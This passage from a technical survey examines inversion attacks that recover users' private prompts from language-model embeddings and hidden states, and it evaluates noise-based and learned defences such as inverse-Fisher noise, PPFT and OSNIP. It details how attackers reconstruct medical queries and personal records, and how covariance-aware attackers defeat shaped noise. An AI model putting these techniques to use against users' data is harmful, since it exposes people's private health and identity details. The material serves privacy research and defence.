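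Vec2Text reconstructs a text from its sentence embedding. It writes a first guess and computes the guess's embedding. It then feeds the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them into a model that writes a better guess, and repeats these steps. The attacker must be able to run the embedding model during the attack but does not need its weights.

Seputis and colleagues repeated the original experiments with the published inverters. On 32-token passages, the first guess was never exactly right, but 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts kept in each round, recovered 94% of the passages exactly. Longer text was much harder to recover. Only 8.1% of passages of about 81 tokens were recovered exactly, though with a different embedding model, and token F1 was 36 on news articles cut to 128 tokens. The inverter trained on 128-token texts also did badly on 32-token ones,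 so recovery depends on the length of the training examples as well as the amount of text in the vector.

A hidden state at the last position is a single vector too, and Luo and colleagues' formula suggests why it reveals less than a full sequence of states. In "Can Maria Keller stop taking lithium?", the largest component of the last state identifies the last token, the question mark. Any information about the other six tokens is mixed together in the small remainder. An attacker with all seven states also has one whose largest component identifies "Keller" and another whose largest component identifies "lithium". A full sequence also grows with the text, while a single vector stays the same size.

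According to the injectivity theorem, the last state still identifies the whole prompt. But an inverter must learn from a limited number of examples how tiny differences between vectors correspond to different texts. The side-channel study, which generated prompts from a single state, used 2.68 million pairs, about 280 times as many as Dong and colleagues used for their long prompts.

Luo and colleagues adapted Vec2Text to hidden states and compared it with their classifier on strings that contained names, dates and other personal details. From the earliest states of Llama-3.2, Vec2Text recovered 32% of the tokens and the classifier recovered 92%. From the last layer, they recovered 15% and 81%. A server in split inference receives a state for every position, so the classifier's figures are the relevant ones.

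### Inversion with the weights and without them

Dong and colleagues also attacked states using the model's weights, without training an inverter. They optimised free vectors, as Qu and colleagues did, and then picked the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The simplest version, *Embedding Recovery*, works on early layers but becomes unstable in deeper ones, where the gradients grow too large. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the gradients reached a size of about 10¹².

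Their remedy, *Token Basis Selection*, writes each free vector as

w = α · arctan(zB), with α = 5/π,

where B is a fixed set of basis vectors from the embedding table and z holds the coefficients that the attacker adjusts. The gradient with respect to z contains the factor α / (1 + (zB)²), which shrinks as the entries of zB grow and so damps the largest steps. The formula also keeps every number in w between −2.5 and 2.5. For Llama-3-8B, the attacker adjusts 4,096 coefficients per token, while an older method from work on sentence embeddings adjusts a score for each of about 128,000 vocabulary entries. That older method recovered no correct tokens at all from layer 2 of Llama-2.

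The table gives results on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers.

| Method | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

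Text is harder to recover from deeper layers with these methods, but they still recover about one in 25 short prompts exactly from the last layer. An attacker with the exact weights can do better by searching token by token, as the vocabulary-matching attack showed on Llama-3.1-8B.

Dong and colleagues then tried to recover the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections, two of health questions and two of programming problems. They used states from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, Token Basis Selection reached an F1 of 97.9 and 96.7 on the health questions and between 92 and 95 on the programming problems. Every recovered prompt contained at least one error. The method recovered the longest prompt, a patient's 4,112-token account of a sexually transmitted infection, with an F1 of 86.88, and almost all of the story is readable. Typical errors are fragments from other languages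 and near neighbours of the right token, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

Token Basis Selection recovered much more text from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, with exact matches for 64% of long prompts from one programming collection and 50% from the other. Dong and colleagues suspect that a design difference in Qwen's attention layers is the cause, but they did not test this. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, the attack took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the 8-billion-parameter model, and it reached an F1 of 88.3 on the mental-health questions.

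An attacker without the weights can first find out which public model the server's model descends from. Dong and colleagues did this by training small networks to reconstruct the states of known models. A network trained on Llama-3's states reconstructs its descendants' states well but unrelated models' states badly. With networks for three model families, they classified descendants almost perfectly. They then trained the public base model to imitate the target's states on NoRobots and ran Token Basis Selection on the imitation.

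Optimisation without the victim's weights worked poorly. On the mental-health questions, F1 was 43.4 for a medical version of Llama-3 and 30.8 for Llama-3.1. Optimisation depends on close agreement between the attacker's layers and the victim's, and small errors in the recovered vectors are enough to make it select the wrong tokens. The T5 inverter, which also doesn't need the weights, did far better on the same questions.

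### When the victim's text or model is different

An inverter's accuracy on text from its training collection is a poor guide to its accuracy on a victim's queries, which may come from another field. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia to recover tokens from layer 32 of GPT-2. It recovered 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text, but only 61% of those in questions from a reading-comprehension test. About a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in the training text. Rare words are the most likely to be missing from training text, and they include many of the names and drugs an attacker would look for.

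They reversed most of the drop in recovery by adding random sequences. For each vocabulary entry missing from the corpus, they built 256 sequences of random length ending in that entry and added the resulting states to the training set. This typically raised recovery by about 20 percentage points. With these states, the Wikipedia classifier recovered 81% to 97% of the tokens in the strings with personal details, across early and late layers of Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2 and GPT-2. The larger training set needed about 30 times as many queries, which matters if the attacker pays for each one.

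A decoder is more sensitive to a change in subject matter, because it also learns which texts are plausible. T5 trained on NoRobots produced no meaningful text from Llama-3.1's hidden states for long programming prompts. In one case, it replaced a database table with a long run of unknown-token markers. On Llama-3.3-70B, its F1 was 90.8 for mental-health questions and 60.4 for programming.

An inversion model rarely has to work on a layer it wasn't trained on, because the operator knows which layer's states arrive and can train on that layer. Whether it works on a modified language model matters more, since users often fine-tune the layers on their own devices. Dong and colleagues trained T5 on states from Llama-3.1 and applied it to states from Llama-3, the earlier version that Llama-3.1 was developed from. F1 on mental-health questions was 78.6, close to the result on Llama-3.1.

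*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) tested a larger change to the model. In decentralised training, several parties each hold some of a model's layers and pass hidden states forward and gradients back. In the paper's scenario, a user fine-tunes a public model on private text, and one of the other parties stores the hidden states it receives. This party has the public version of the earlier layers but never sees how training changes them.

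The attacker runs Wikipedia text through the public version of the victim's model to get pairs of hidden states and text, then trains an inverter on them. The inverter has 12 layers of the same type as the victim's model. This *activation inversion attack* works because fine-tuning changes the hidden states only a little. A text's states before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) close to 1 in early layers and above 0.5 in late ones.

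Dai and colleagues fine-tuned three models for five passes over the private text, enough to make them overfit and move their hidden states as far as possible from those of the public versions. They divided each model into six stages and put the attacker at the third. Across four private collections, the ROUGE-L similarity between recovered and original text was between 0.79 and 0.98. One collection consisted of invented personal records. The table shows how often the attack recovered an entire detail correctly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

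| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Job | 97% | 98% | 89% |
| Social security number | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Bitcoin address | 22% | 4% | 3% |

The attack did worst on long random strings, because one wrong character makes the whole string wrong and the surrounding words don't help to guess it. It still got most of their characters right. For comparison, prompting the fine-tuned models to repeat the records produced at most 18% of the email addresses and almost no phone numbers.

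The inverter failed when Dai and colleagues built it from another model family's layers. For the personal records and Bloom-7B1, the recovered text had a perplexity of 17 with Bloom layers and over 7,000 with layers in the style of Mistral or Qwen2.5, although all of these inverters had done well on Wikipedia text. This is probably a weakness of their inverter and not a general limit on the method, since the T5 inverter and the six-layer classifier share no design with the models they attack.

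### Four simple defences

Dong and colleagues tested four ways of perturbing the hidden states from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The attacker used the T5 inverter, trained on NoRobots, to recover mental-health questions. The researchers measured utility on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Setting | MMLU accuracy | Recovery by the inverter |
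|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | F1 88.8 |
| Quantised weights | 8-bit | 65% | F1 88.8 |
| Quantised weights | 4-bit | 62% | F1 88.6 |
| Dropout, which sets random entries of the states to zero | 70% or more of entries | close to 25% | text similarity still above 70 |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings | σ = 0.01 | below 40% | almost unchanged |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings | σ = 0.05 or 0.1 | close to 25% | attack defeated |
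| Laplace noise on the states | ε = 5,000, values clipped at 200 | slightly lower | unchanged |

No setting both protected the text and kept the model useful. Quantisation reduced accuracy only a little but did not hinder the inverter. Noise on the embeddings made the model nearly useless before it affected recovery. The Laplace noise has a differential-privacy parameter, ε, and changing the input can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 5,000, that limit is too large to matter in practice.

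The dropout result is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Text similarity compares the sentence embeddings of the recovered and original texts on a scale up to 100, and poor reconstructions can score quite high. In the experiments on short prompts, the older method that got no tokens right still scored 44. When Dong and colleagues attacked the medical model through an imitation, their reconstructions scored 72 on similarity but only 43 on F1. A reconstruction with a similarity just above 70 may therefore still miss much of the text.

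Token Basis Selection recovered nothing meaningful from states with Laplace noise, even at the weakest noise Dong and colleagues tried. The T5 inverter could still recover the text, so someone who tested the defence only with Token Basis Selection would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

Seputis and colleagues' test of a defence for sentence embeddings has a similar gap. Rounding the vectors to 8 bits left search quality almost unchanged and cut Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, from 59 to 19 on one collection. But they used the published Vec2Text inverter, which was trained on unrounded vectors. An attacker who expects rounding can train the inverter on rounded vectors.

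## Random noise and the attacker who knows its shape

With random noise, the device draws a random vector ξ for each state h and sends h + ξ. The server's operator doesn't know ξ but can usually learn its distribution from the client software.

A designer chooses the size and shape of the noise distribution. For a state of d numbers, the *covariance matrix* Σ describes both in a d × d table. The diagonal entries give the variance of the noise in each number, and the other entries give how the noise in one number varies with the noise in another. *Isotropic* noise has the same variance σ² in every direction.

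### What the noise costs

A model reacts strongly to some changes in its hidden state and barely to others. The *Fisher information* F, also a d × d table, measures this sensitivity. If g is the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to the state, F is the average of ggᵀ over the tokens the model might produce and over many prompts. For a unit vector u, uᵀFu is the average squared rate at which the log-probability changes as the state moves along u.

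A small shift δ changes the output probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. Averaging over random shifts with covariance Σ gives

expected KL ≈ ½ tr(FΣ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the noise in each number is independent, each number adds half its sensitivity times its noise variance. A designer can therefore add a lot of noise cheaply wherever the model is insensitive.

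The formula holds only for small noise. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), a single-author preprint from May, gives 8.49 as the trace of F in Mistral-7B. For isotropic noise with σ = 0.1, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.04 nats, and the measured value was 0.12 nats. With σ = 1, it predicts 4.2 nats, and the measured value was 7.1 nats. With σ = 2, it predicts 17 nats, but the measured divergence had levelled off at 8.0 nats.

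### What a differential-privacy parameter promises

Many designers set the amount of noise by differential privacy. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S).

Gaussian noise needs a slightly looser version, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. The designer decides what "neighbouring" means. For prompts, the usual choice is two texts that differ in one token.

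Suppose the server's operator already knows the whole query about Maria Keller except the drug, and thinks lithium and ibuprofen equally likely. If ε = 1 for everything the device sends, the operator can be at most 73% sure of the right drug. The limit is 95% with ε = 3 and 99.97% with ε = 8. With ε = 16 the odds can reach almost nine million to one, so the guarantee no longer protects the word. These are upper limits, and a given attack may reveal much less. The limits loosen as the texts differ more, and for two queries that differ in all seven tokens, the bound on the odds is e^(7ε). If the designer computed ε for a single vector, the values for all the vectors the device sends must also be added together.

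The server computes its answer from the noised states alone, so the same limit applies to the answer. If the right reply about lithium is "No" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, then with ε = 1 it must also give "No" a probability of at least 0.33 when the drug is ibuprofen. A strict guarantee prevents the answer from depending much on any single word, including the drug's name, which mostly determines the right answer here.

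The label "differentially private" can also mislead in two ways. First, differentially private training protects the training data but does not protect later queries. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 Small this way at ε = 2, 4 and 8, then tried to match the hidden states of 1,500 new prompts to their texts, and succeeded every time. Second, an ε measured on examples guarantees nothing about other inputs. Bell computed ε for added noise from 500 pairs of prompts per model, which shows only how distinguishable those pairs are. The same amount of noise can also give very different values in different models. Isotropic noise with σ = 5 gave an ε of 9.7 for Mistral-7B, 342 for GPT-2 Small and 957 for DeepSeek-R1-14B.

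### Two ways to rank the candidates

The attacker's method matters as much as the amount of noise. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and there are two candidate texts, A with the state (0, 0) and B with the state (3, 1). The device adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the first number and 0.1 to the second. The true text is A, and the server receives (8, 0.05).

A static attacker measures plain distance. The received state lies 8.0 from A and 5.1 from B, so this attacker wrongly picks B. An adaptive attacker first divides the difference in each coordinate by the standard deviation of the noise in that coordinate. The differences become 0.8 and 0.5 for A, and 0.5 and −9.5 for B. Noise almost never produces a deviation of 9.5 standard deviations, so this attacker picks A.

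The second attacker uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, whose square for a received state y and a candidate state c is

(y − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − c).

The inverse of Σ gives little weight to directions with much noise and great weight to directions with little.

The static attacker errs when 3ξ₁ + ξ₂ exceeds 5, half the squared distance between the candidates. This sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, so the error rate is Φ(−5/30), or about 43%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The adaptive attacker's error rate is Φ(−½ √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)), where δ = (3, 1) is the difference between the candidates. Since δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 9/100 + 1/0.01 = 100.09, this rate is Φ(−5.0), about 3 in 10 million.

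Suppose the model's sensitivity is 0.0001 in the first number and 1 in the second. The expected loss of utility from this noise is then ½(0.0001 × 100 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.01 nats. Isotropic noise with the same expected loss would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the static attacker would almost never err against it. The shaped noise reduces that attacker's accuracy almost to that of a coin flip, which is why a designer would like it. But it leaves the second number nearly exact, and the adaptive attacker needs only that number.

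### A thirteen-fold gain that disappeared

Bell found the same pattern in real models. In these experiments, the device releases only the last token's hidden state at a single layer for each prompt, and the prompts are Wikipedia passages of 32 or 64 tokens. The attacker has a list of candidate texts that includes the right one and picks the closest match. This is easier than recovering a text without such a list, but token-by-token search makes the same comparison at each position, with the vocabulary as its list.

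The most elaborate of four noise shapes, which Bell calls generalized-eigen noise, uses 128 of the 4,096 directions in Mistral-7B's states. In these directions, texts differ most for each unit of damage to the predictions. An attacker using plain distance to pick the right text from a list of 500 succeeded 7% of the time against this noise, and 93% to 95% of the time against the other three shapes at about the same KL divergence.

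An attacker who knew the covariance picked the right text 100% of the time, at every noise level. The noise covers 128 directions, so the attacker looks for an exact match in the other 3,968. Bell proves that this works against any noise that misses some directions, provided the candidates differ there. Adding faint noise to the missed directions helps little, because the attacker's error rate shrinks exponentially as that noise gets weaker. The added noise has to be strong before it protects anything, and by then the total noise is close to isotropic.

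The 13-fold gain was not a usable defence in any case. Bell measured it at a divergence of 7.05 nats and describes 5.29 nats, in another test on the same model, as enough to make next-token predictions essentially random. Isotropic noise also ruined the model's predictions before it stopped the attack. At σ = 1 the divergence was 7.1 nats, but the static attacker still chose correctly 94% of the time. The attack failed in most cases only at σ = 2.

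Bell also derives the covariance that minimises the adaptive attacker's average signal for a given loss of utility. For Mistral-7B, the predicted gain over isotropic noise is 1,043 against an attacker using plain distance but only 3.8 against one using Mahalanobis distance. The largest predicted gain against the Mahalanobis attacker across five models was 9.3. Even these predictions are optimistic, because the attacker still identified every prompt from a list of 50,000 texts when this noise was applied at the middle layers of Phi-2, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B with σ = 5.

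### No middle ground in 1,536 settings

The preprint's title comes from a larger sweep over 32 combinations of model and layer across five models. Bell counted a setting as moderately useful if the model's most likely next token stayed the same for at least half of the prompts, and as moderately private if the best of several attackers identified at most half of the prompts. Both thresholds are lenient, since a setting that met them could still change the predicted token for half of the prompts and reveal half of the prompts to an attacker.

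None of the 1,536 covariances met both, even when Bell lowered the utility threshold to 20%. At 10%, three did, all in the first two layers of GPT-2 Small.

The count of 1,536 covariances makes the result sound broader than it is. It includes every combination of noise shape, strength, model and layer, about 48 per layer, so many of the covariances are the same shape at different strengths. A coarse grid of strengths could miss a narrow usable band, because the attacker's error rate follows the tail of the normal distribution and the state changes abruptly from readable to unreadable. Bell leaves finer steps in strength for future work. The tests also use only the last token's state, whereas in split inference the server receives a state for every position, which would make the defender's task harder.

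Compressing the state before release did no better. Bell trained a small network to reduce the state of GPT-2 Small from 768 numbers to between 16 and 128, aiming to keep only what the predictions need. None of the 44 versions met both thresholds. Without noise, the best version preserved the top prediction for 41.5% of prompts but revealed every prompt. With moderate noise, versions that revealed between 26% and 34% of the prompts preserved the top prediction for at most 5.5%.

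### What the lower bound proves

Bell also proves a theorem about all Gaussian noise with some variance in every direction. Let K be the utility budget, so that ½ tr(FΣ) ≤ K. Then there is a difference Δ between states, with ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ², for which

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≥ ρ²d / (2K).

The left side, which was 100.09 in the two-number example, determines how well the adaptive attacker can tell two states apart.

The proof rescales the coordinates so that the model is equally sensitive in every direction. The total noise variance is then at most 2K across d directions, so at least one direction has a variance of 2K/d or less. A difference of length ρ in that direction gives at least the signal in the formula. With d = 4,096, K = 1 and ρ = 1, the signal is at least 2,048 and the chance of confusing the two states is below 10⁻¹¹⁰, even though the model's predictions from the two states differ by only about half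 a nat.

The theorem therefore rules out Gaussian noise that does little harm to the model's output and hides every possible difference between states. It does not establish whether two real texts differ in the exposed direction, because there are finitely many prompts and the differences between their states are a small part of those the theorem allows. Bell makes this point in the main text and concludes that the bound does not by itself explain why none of the 1,536 settings worked. One of the appendices nevertheless cites the theorem as the explanation. The main text is correct, and the failure of all the settings remains an observation about the models and noise shapes in the sweep.

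### Noise that hides the text and ruins the answer

One noise shape, *diagonal inverse-Fisher noise*, did stop the attackers. It gives each number in the state a variance inversely proportional to the model's sensitivity to that number, sᵢ = 2K/(d·Fᵢᵢ), so that every number contributes K/d to the total K. Bell proves that among noise shapes that treat the numbers independently, this one minimises the worst-case signal when differences between states are weighted by the same sensitivities. With σ = 5 and a list of 50,000 texts, no attacker identified more than 0.1% of the prompts at any of the 32 combinations of model and layer.

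The divergence from the unaltered output was 8.7 to 8.8 nats for Mistral-7B, about 9 for Phi-2, 15 for DeepSeek-R1-14B and almost 16 for Qwen3-14B. For GPT-2 Small it ranged from 9.5 to 13.6 across the layers. A model that ignored the query and gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original by at most ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. At its worst layer, the defended GPT-2 matched the original model's output less closely than a uniform guess would, so the noise that hides the text from the attacker also keeps the model from using it.

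The 0.1% makes the comparison with other shapes look clearer than it is, because the comparison holds σ constant, and the same σ can do different amounts of damage depending on the shape. When Bell matched the measured ε instead, isotropic noise was best or tied for best on all five models at ε = 1, and inverse-Fisher noise was best on all five at ε = 16. Every shape kept the attacker to 8.2% or less at these settings, but did roughly 8 to 15 nats of damage. In another test with matched utility budgets, isotropic noise often protected Mistral-7B and the 14-billion-parameter models better than inverse-Fisher noise.

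A designer also has to know F. For the three largest models, Bell estimated it from 200 prompts, although each hidden state has 4,096 or 5,120 numbers. The 128 most sensitive directions found in one half of a fresh sample accounted for over 99% of the sensitivity in that half but only 5% to 7% in the other, so the estimate mostly reflected the sample it came from. Inverse-Fisher noise needs only the diagonal of F, which is easier to estimate, but a defence that depends on individual directions would need far more data.

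### Inverters trained on noised states

Bell also tested a learned inverter with 57 million parameters that receives one state per token, as a split-inference server does. The states came from the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small. For each defence, Bell trained the inverter on states with that defence applied and tested it on 500 passages of 32 tokens.

| Defence | Passages recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
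|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Isotropic noise, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Diagonal inverse-Fisher noise, σ = 5 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Exact match again understates the leak under isotropic noise, since the inverter missed only one or two of the 32 tokens in the average passage. The last row is strong evidence that this inverter learned almost nothing from the noised states. Bell didn't run the inverter on blank input, so the 1.1% may come only from guessing common words. That row also has the divergence of 9.5 nats or more described above.

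In a second set of experiments, the inverter had to reconstruct all 32 tokens from the last token's state alone. It never recovered a passage exactly, even without noise. The table shows the share of tokens it got right on GPT-2 Small after training on 500,000 examples. The third column gives the best result from four inverters, one trained on clean states and three on states with different kinds of noise.

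| Noise, σ = 5 | Inverter trained on clean states | Best of four inverters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Generalized-eigen | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Isotropic | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Isotropic outside the 128 most sensitive directions | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Optimal against Mahalanobis ranking | 5.5% | 7.3% |

The order is the reverse of what theory predicted. Generalized-eigen noise, which the distance-based attacker defeated completely, protected best against the inverter. The noise derived as optimal against the distance-based attacker hardly hindered the inverter. Bell attributes this to the optimal shape putting most of the noise in directions that the inverter doesn't use.

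The evidence doesn't support Bell's further claim that noise confined to a few directions is a fundamental obstacle to learned inversion. The directions without noise keep their exact values, and an attacker who knows the covariance can delete the noised directions before training the inverter. The inverter trained on generalized-eigen noise recovered only 1.4% of tokens even from clean states, which suggests that its training failed. All three noise-trained inverters were also trained on noise with σ = 1 but tested on noise with σ = 5, which has 25 times the variance. Training on noised states raised recovery by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and an attacker who trained on matching noise might gain more.

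Attacks of this kind existed before the preprint. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference CCS, describes BiSR, an attack on users who fine-tune a split model on private text. In the paper's split of LLaMA2-7B, the device holds the first two and last two layers and the server holds the 28 between them. Like the activation inversion attack of Dai and colleagues, BiSR starts with an inverter trained on the public version of the model. It then refines the text by optimisation, using both the states the device sends forward and the gradients that pass back during training.

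To cope with noise, the BiSR inverter uses a mixture of experts, a network that combines specialised sub-networks according to the input. Chen and colleagues tested it against three defences: adding noise to the embeddings and then switching to the nearest real token, adding Laplace noise to the states, and training with a penalty that makes the states less correlated with the text. They report that it could still reconstruct private text under all three.

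### Teaching the model to read through the noise

The formula ½ tr(FΣ) describes a model trained without noise, but a provider can train the model to handle it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to do this called Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning (PPFT). A small encoder on the user's device turns the prompt into one vector per token and averages each run of four neighbouring vectors. The query about Maria Keller becomes two vectors, one for "Can Maria Keller stop" and one for "taking lithium?". The device adds Laplace noise to each vector and rescales the result. The server's model first learns to answer from the averaged vectors, and then from noised vectors on medical or legal questions.

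The noise provides a weaker form of differential privacy called d_χ-privacy, which replaces the factor e^ε with e^(εd), where d is the distance between the two inputs. Similar inputs are hard to tell apart, but distant ones may be easy to distinguish. Because ε is a rate per unit of distance here, it can't be compared with the values of ε given earlier.

The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B as the server's model.

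| Test set | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pri-DDX (medical) | 59.2% | 92.8% |
| Pri-NLICE (medical) | 69.8% | 90.5% |
| Pri-SLJA (legal) | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Average | 73.1% | 92.9% |

This is much better than the 63.4% average of the best rival method in the same comparison. The noise still lowers accuracy by about 20 points on average and about four points on the legal questions, and a third of the correct diagnoses on Pri-DDX are lost. The 95.6% that Yoon and colleagues call accuracy on the legal questions is actually the ratio of the two figures in the table.

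Yoon and colleagues give an example of an inversion attack on a noised prompt. The original described a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis and a family history of pancreatic cancer. The reconstruction described a 28-year-old woman with asthma and repeated "asthma attack" dozens of times. It got the diagnosis and symptoms wrong but kept stock phrases such as "has a history of", "presents the symptoms of" and "What is the likely diagnosis?". The inverter could have learned these phrases from its training data, but ROUGE-L, the score Yoon and colleagues use for leakage, would count them as recovered text. The score can therefore overstate leakage on such prompts. Yoon and colleagues also trained attackers on noised embeddings, which improved the attacks but did not achieve full recovery.

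The accuracy of the server's model limits what the noise can hide. If it names the right diagnosis for 59% of patients, the vectors still carry enough information to identify the disease in those cases, and the operator can read the reply.

The user's device can also repair the damage done by the noise. In HiddenEcho, by Li, Li and Yang, the server returns hidden states to the device, where a small module corrects them using the user's embeddings. This weakens the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, because the limit that differential privacy sets on the server's output does not apply to a result the device computes from the original text. The final answer can depend on "lithium" even if the server's states hardly do. At a given noise level, the server's operator learns no more than before, as long as the device keeps the corrected states and the answer to itself. Correction improves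 privacy indirectly, by letting the designer add more noise before the answers become too poor to use. The drawbacks are extra traffic and more work on the device, which has to supply whatever the noise removed from the server's computation.

### Building a model that tolerates noise

Bell addresses the lack of a workable middle ground with a different model, the *split-memory transformer*. It divides each hidden state into a narrow trunk of 64 or 128 numbers and a wide memory that holds the rest. Only the trunk feeds the output, and the memory influences the trunk through a gate that starts almost closed. The model is therefore most sensitive to changes in the trunk, so the device can add heavy noise to the memory with little effect on the output.

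At about 90 million parameters, the version with a 64-number trunk had a predicted gain over isotropic noise of 21 to 33 at the three layers tested, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for an ordinary model of the same size. The gain varies between runs. At the same size, three runs of the version with a 128-number trunk, differing only in their random seed, gave 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4.

The 64-number trunk makes the language model worse. After the same amount of training text, its loss was 6.08, compared with 4.23 for the ordinary model, which corresponds to perplexities of about 437 and 69. Across models from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, the gap in loss grew from 1.18 to 2.15 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 3 for the smallest model and almost 9 for the largest. One appendix calls the increase in loss small, based on a baseline loss of about 5.6, but that baseline conflicts with both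 the main results and the scaling study.

Bell plots three layers of the split-memory model in the region of moderate utility and privacy. Utility on that plot means agreement with the unperturbed model, so a weak language model can score well if its perturbed outputs match its unperturbed ones. The predicted gain is also an uncertain guide to privacy. It was 8.3 for the middle layer of Qwen3-14B, where the adaptive attacker identified every prompt.

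## Perturbations chosen so that the answers do not change

Shaped noise fails against an attacker who knows its shape, because the device can add almost no noise in the directions the model depends on. A designer can drop the randomness and train a small network to choose a replacement for each vector. The replacement can lie far from the original as long as the model gives the same answers with either.

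Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the model's predictions depend only on the third. To hide the embedding of "lithium", (3, 0, 1), the device sends (−0.33, 2.98, 1), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original. The model's answer stays the same because the third number is still 1. An operator who compares the vector with the embedding table finds no resemblance to the entry for "lithium". But an operator who knows that only the third number matters can ignore the other two, and can identify the token if "lithium" is the only one whose third number is 1.

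### The semantic null space

OSNIP is the main system of this kind. The device looks up the embedding h of each token, and a small network, the encryptor, turns it into a vector z. The server then runs the unmodified model on z, and f denotes everything the server computes. Cao and colleagues define the *semantic null space* of h as the set of vectors z for which the output distributions f(h) and f(z) differ by no more than a tolerance δ. The name comes from linear algebra, where adding a vector from a matrix's null space to an input leaves the output unchanged. A language model is not linear, so this set is different for every h.

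The second condition, |cos(h, z)| ≤ ε, keeps z nearly orthogonal to h. OSNIP looks for vectors that meet both conditions.

An existence theorem gives a case in which such vectors must exist. Let α be the share of all directions that preserve the output, within the tolerance, for vectors as long as h. If the embedding has d numbers and

α > 2 · exp(−(d − 2)ε²/2),

at least one vector meets both conditions. The proof is a counting argument. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to h, and the remaining directions make up at most the share on the right-hand side. If the output-preserving directions take up more room than that, some of them must be nearly orthogonal to h. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about three in a billion.

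Cao and colleagues assume a sufficient α without measuring it, although the requirement looks easy to meet. Ordinary robustness would not make α large enough. Even if turning the vector by up to 60 degrees never changed the model's answer, the tolerated directions would make up less than one part in 10²⁵⁵ of all directions. The theorem also concerns a single vector, while the device has to replace every embedding in the prompt at once. The trained encryptor does find suitable vectors, which is better evidence than the theorem that they exist.

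### How the encryptor learns

A trusted third party trains the encryptor, using gradients from the provider's model, and gives it to the users. Each user has a secret key k, which the encryptor takes as a second input. Training minimises

KL(f(h) ‖ f(z)) + λ₁ · max(0, |cos(h, z)| − ε) + λ₂ · max(0, m − ‖z₁ − z₂‖).

The KL term keeps the output probabilities close to the original ones. The cosine term is a *hinge*, a penalty that is zero up to a threshold. With ε = 0.1, a cosine of 0.4 adds 0.3 · λ₁ to the loss, and a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 adds nothing. The last term pushes z₁ and z₂, the replacements for the same embedding under two different keys, at least a distance m apart. Without it, the network could learn to ignore the key.

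After each perturbation, the encryptor rescales the vector to its original length, because changing the length would disturb the attention layers. The two penalties start at zero and grow over the first training steps. Whenever the KL divergence rises too far, the training program reduces them, so usefulness takes priority. The training texts were 65,000 general instructions and science questions.

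### Results on usefulness and nearest-neighbour search

Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on ten question sets and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Their simplest attack compares each perturbed embedding with every entry in the embedding table and succeeds if the right token is among the ten nearest.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, OSNIP | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, OSNIP | Right token among ten nearest |
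|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.747 | 0.748 | 6.73 | 6.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.717 | 0.708 | 7.59 | 7.69 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.597 | 0.588 | 9.63 | 12.58 | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.473 | 0.480 | 8.63 | 11.27 | 6.6% |

On Qwen3-32B, three rival methods that replace words in the text kept between 48% and 70% of the model's accuracy, and the same attack still recovered between 32% and 76% of the tokens. The encryptor added about one millisecond per prompt in a test on Llama-3.2-3B, and the encryptor kept the model far more useful than random noise did.

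The smallest model is an exception. Its average accuracy rose only because its score on a sentiment test went from 58.0% to 73.3%, which means at least 15% of its answers on that test changed. Its average on the other nine tests fell from 46.1% to 45.2%.

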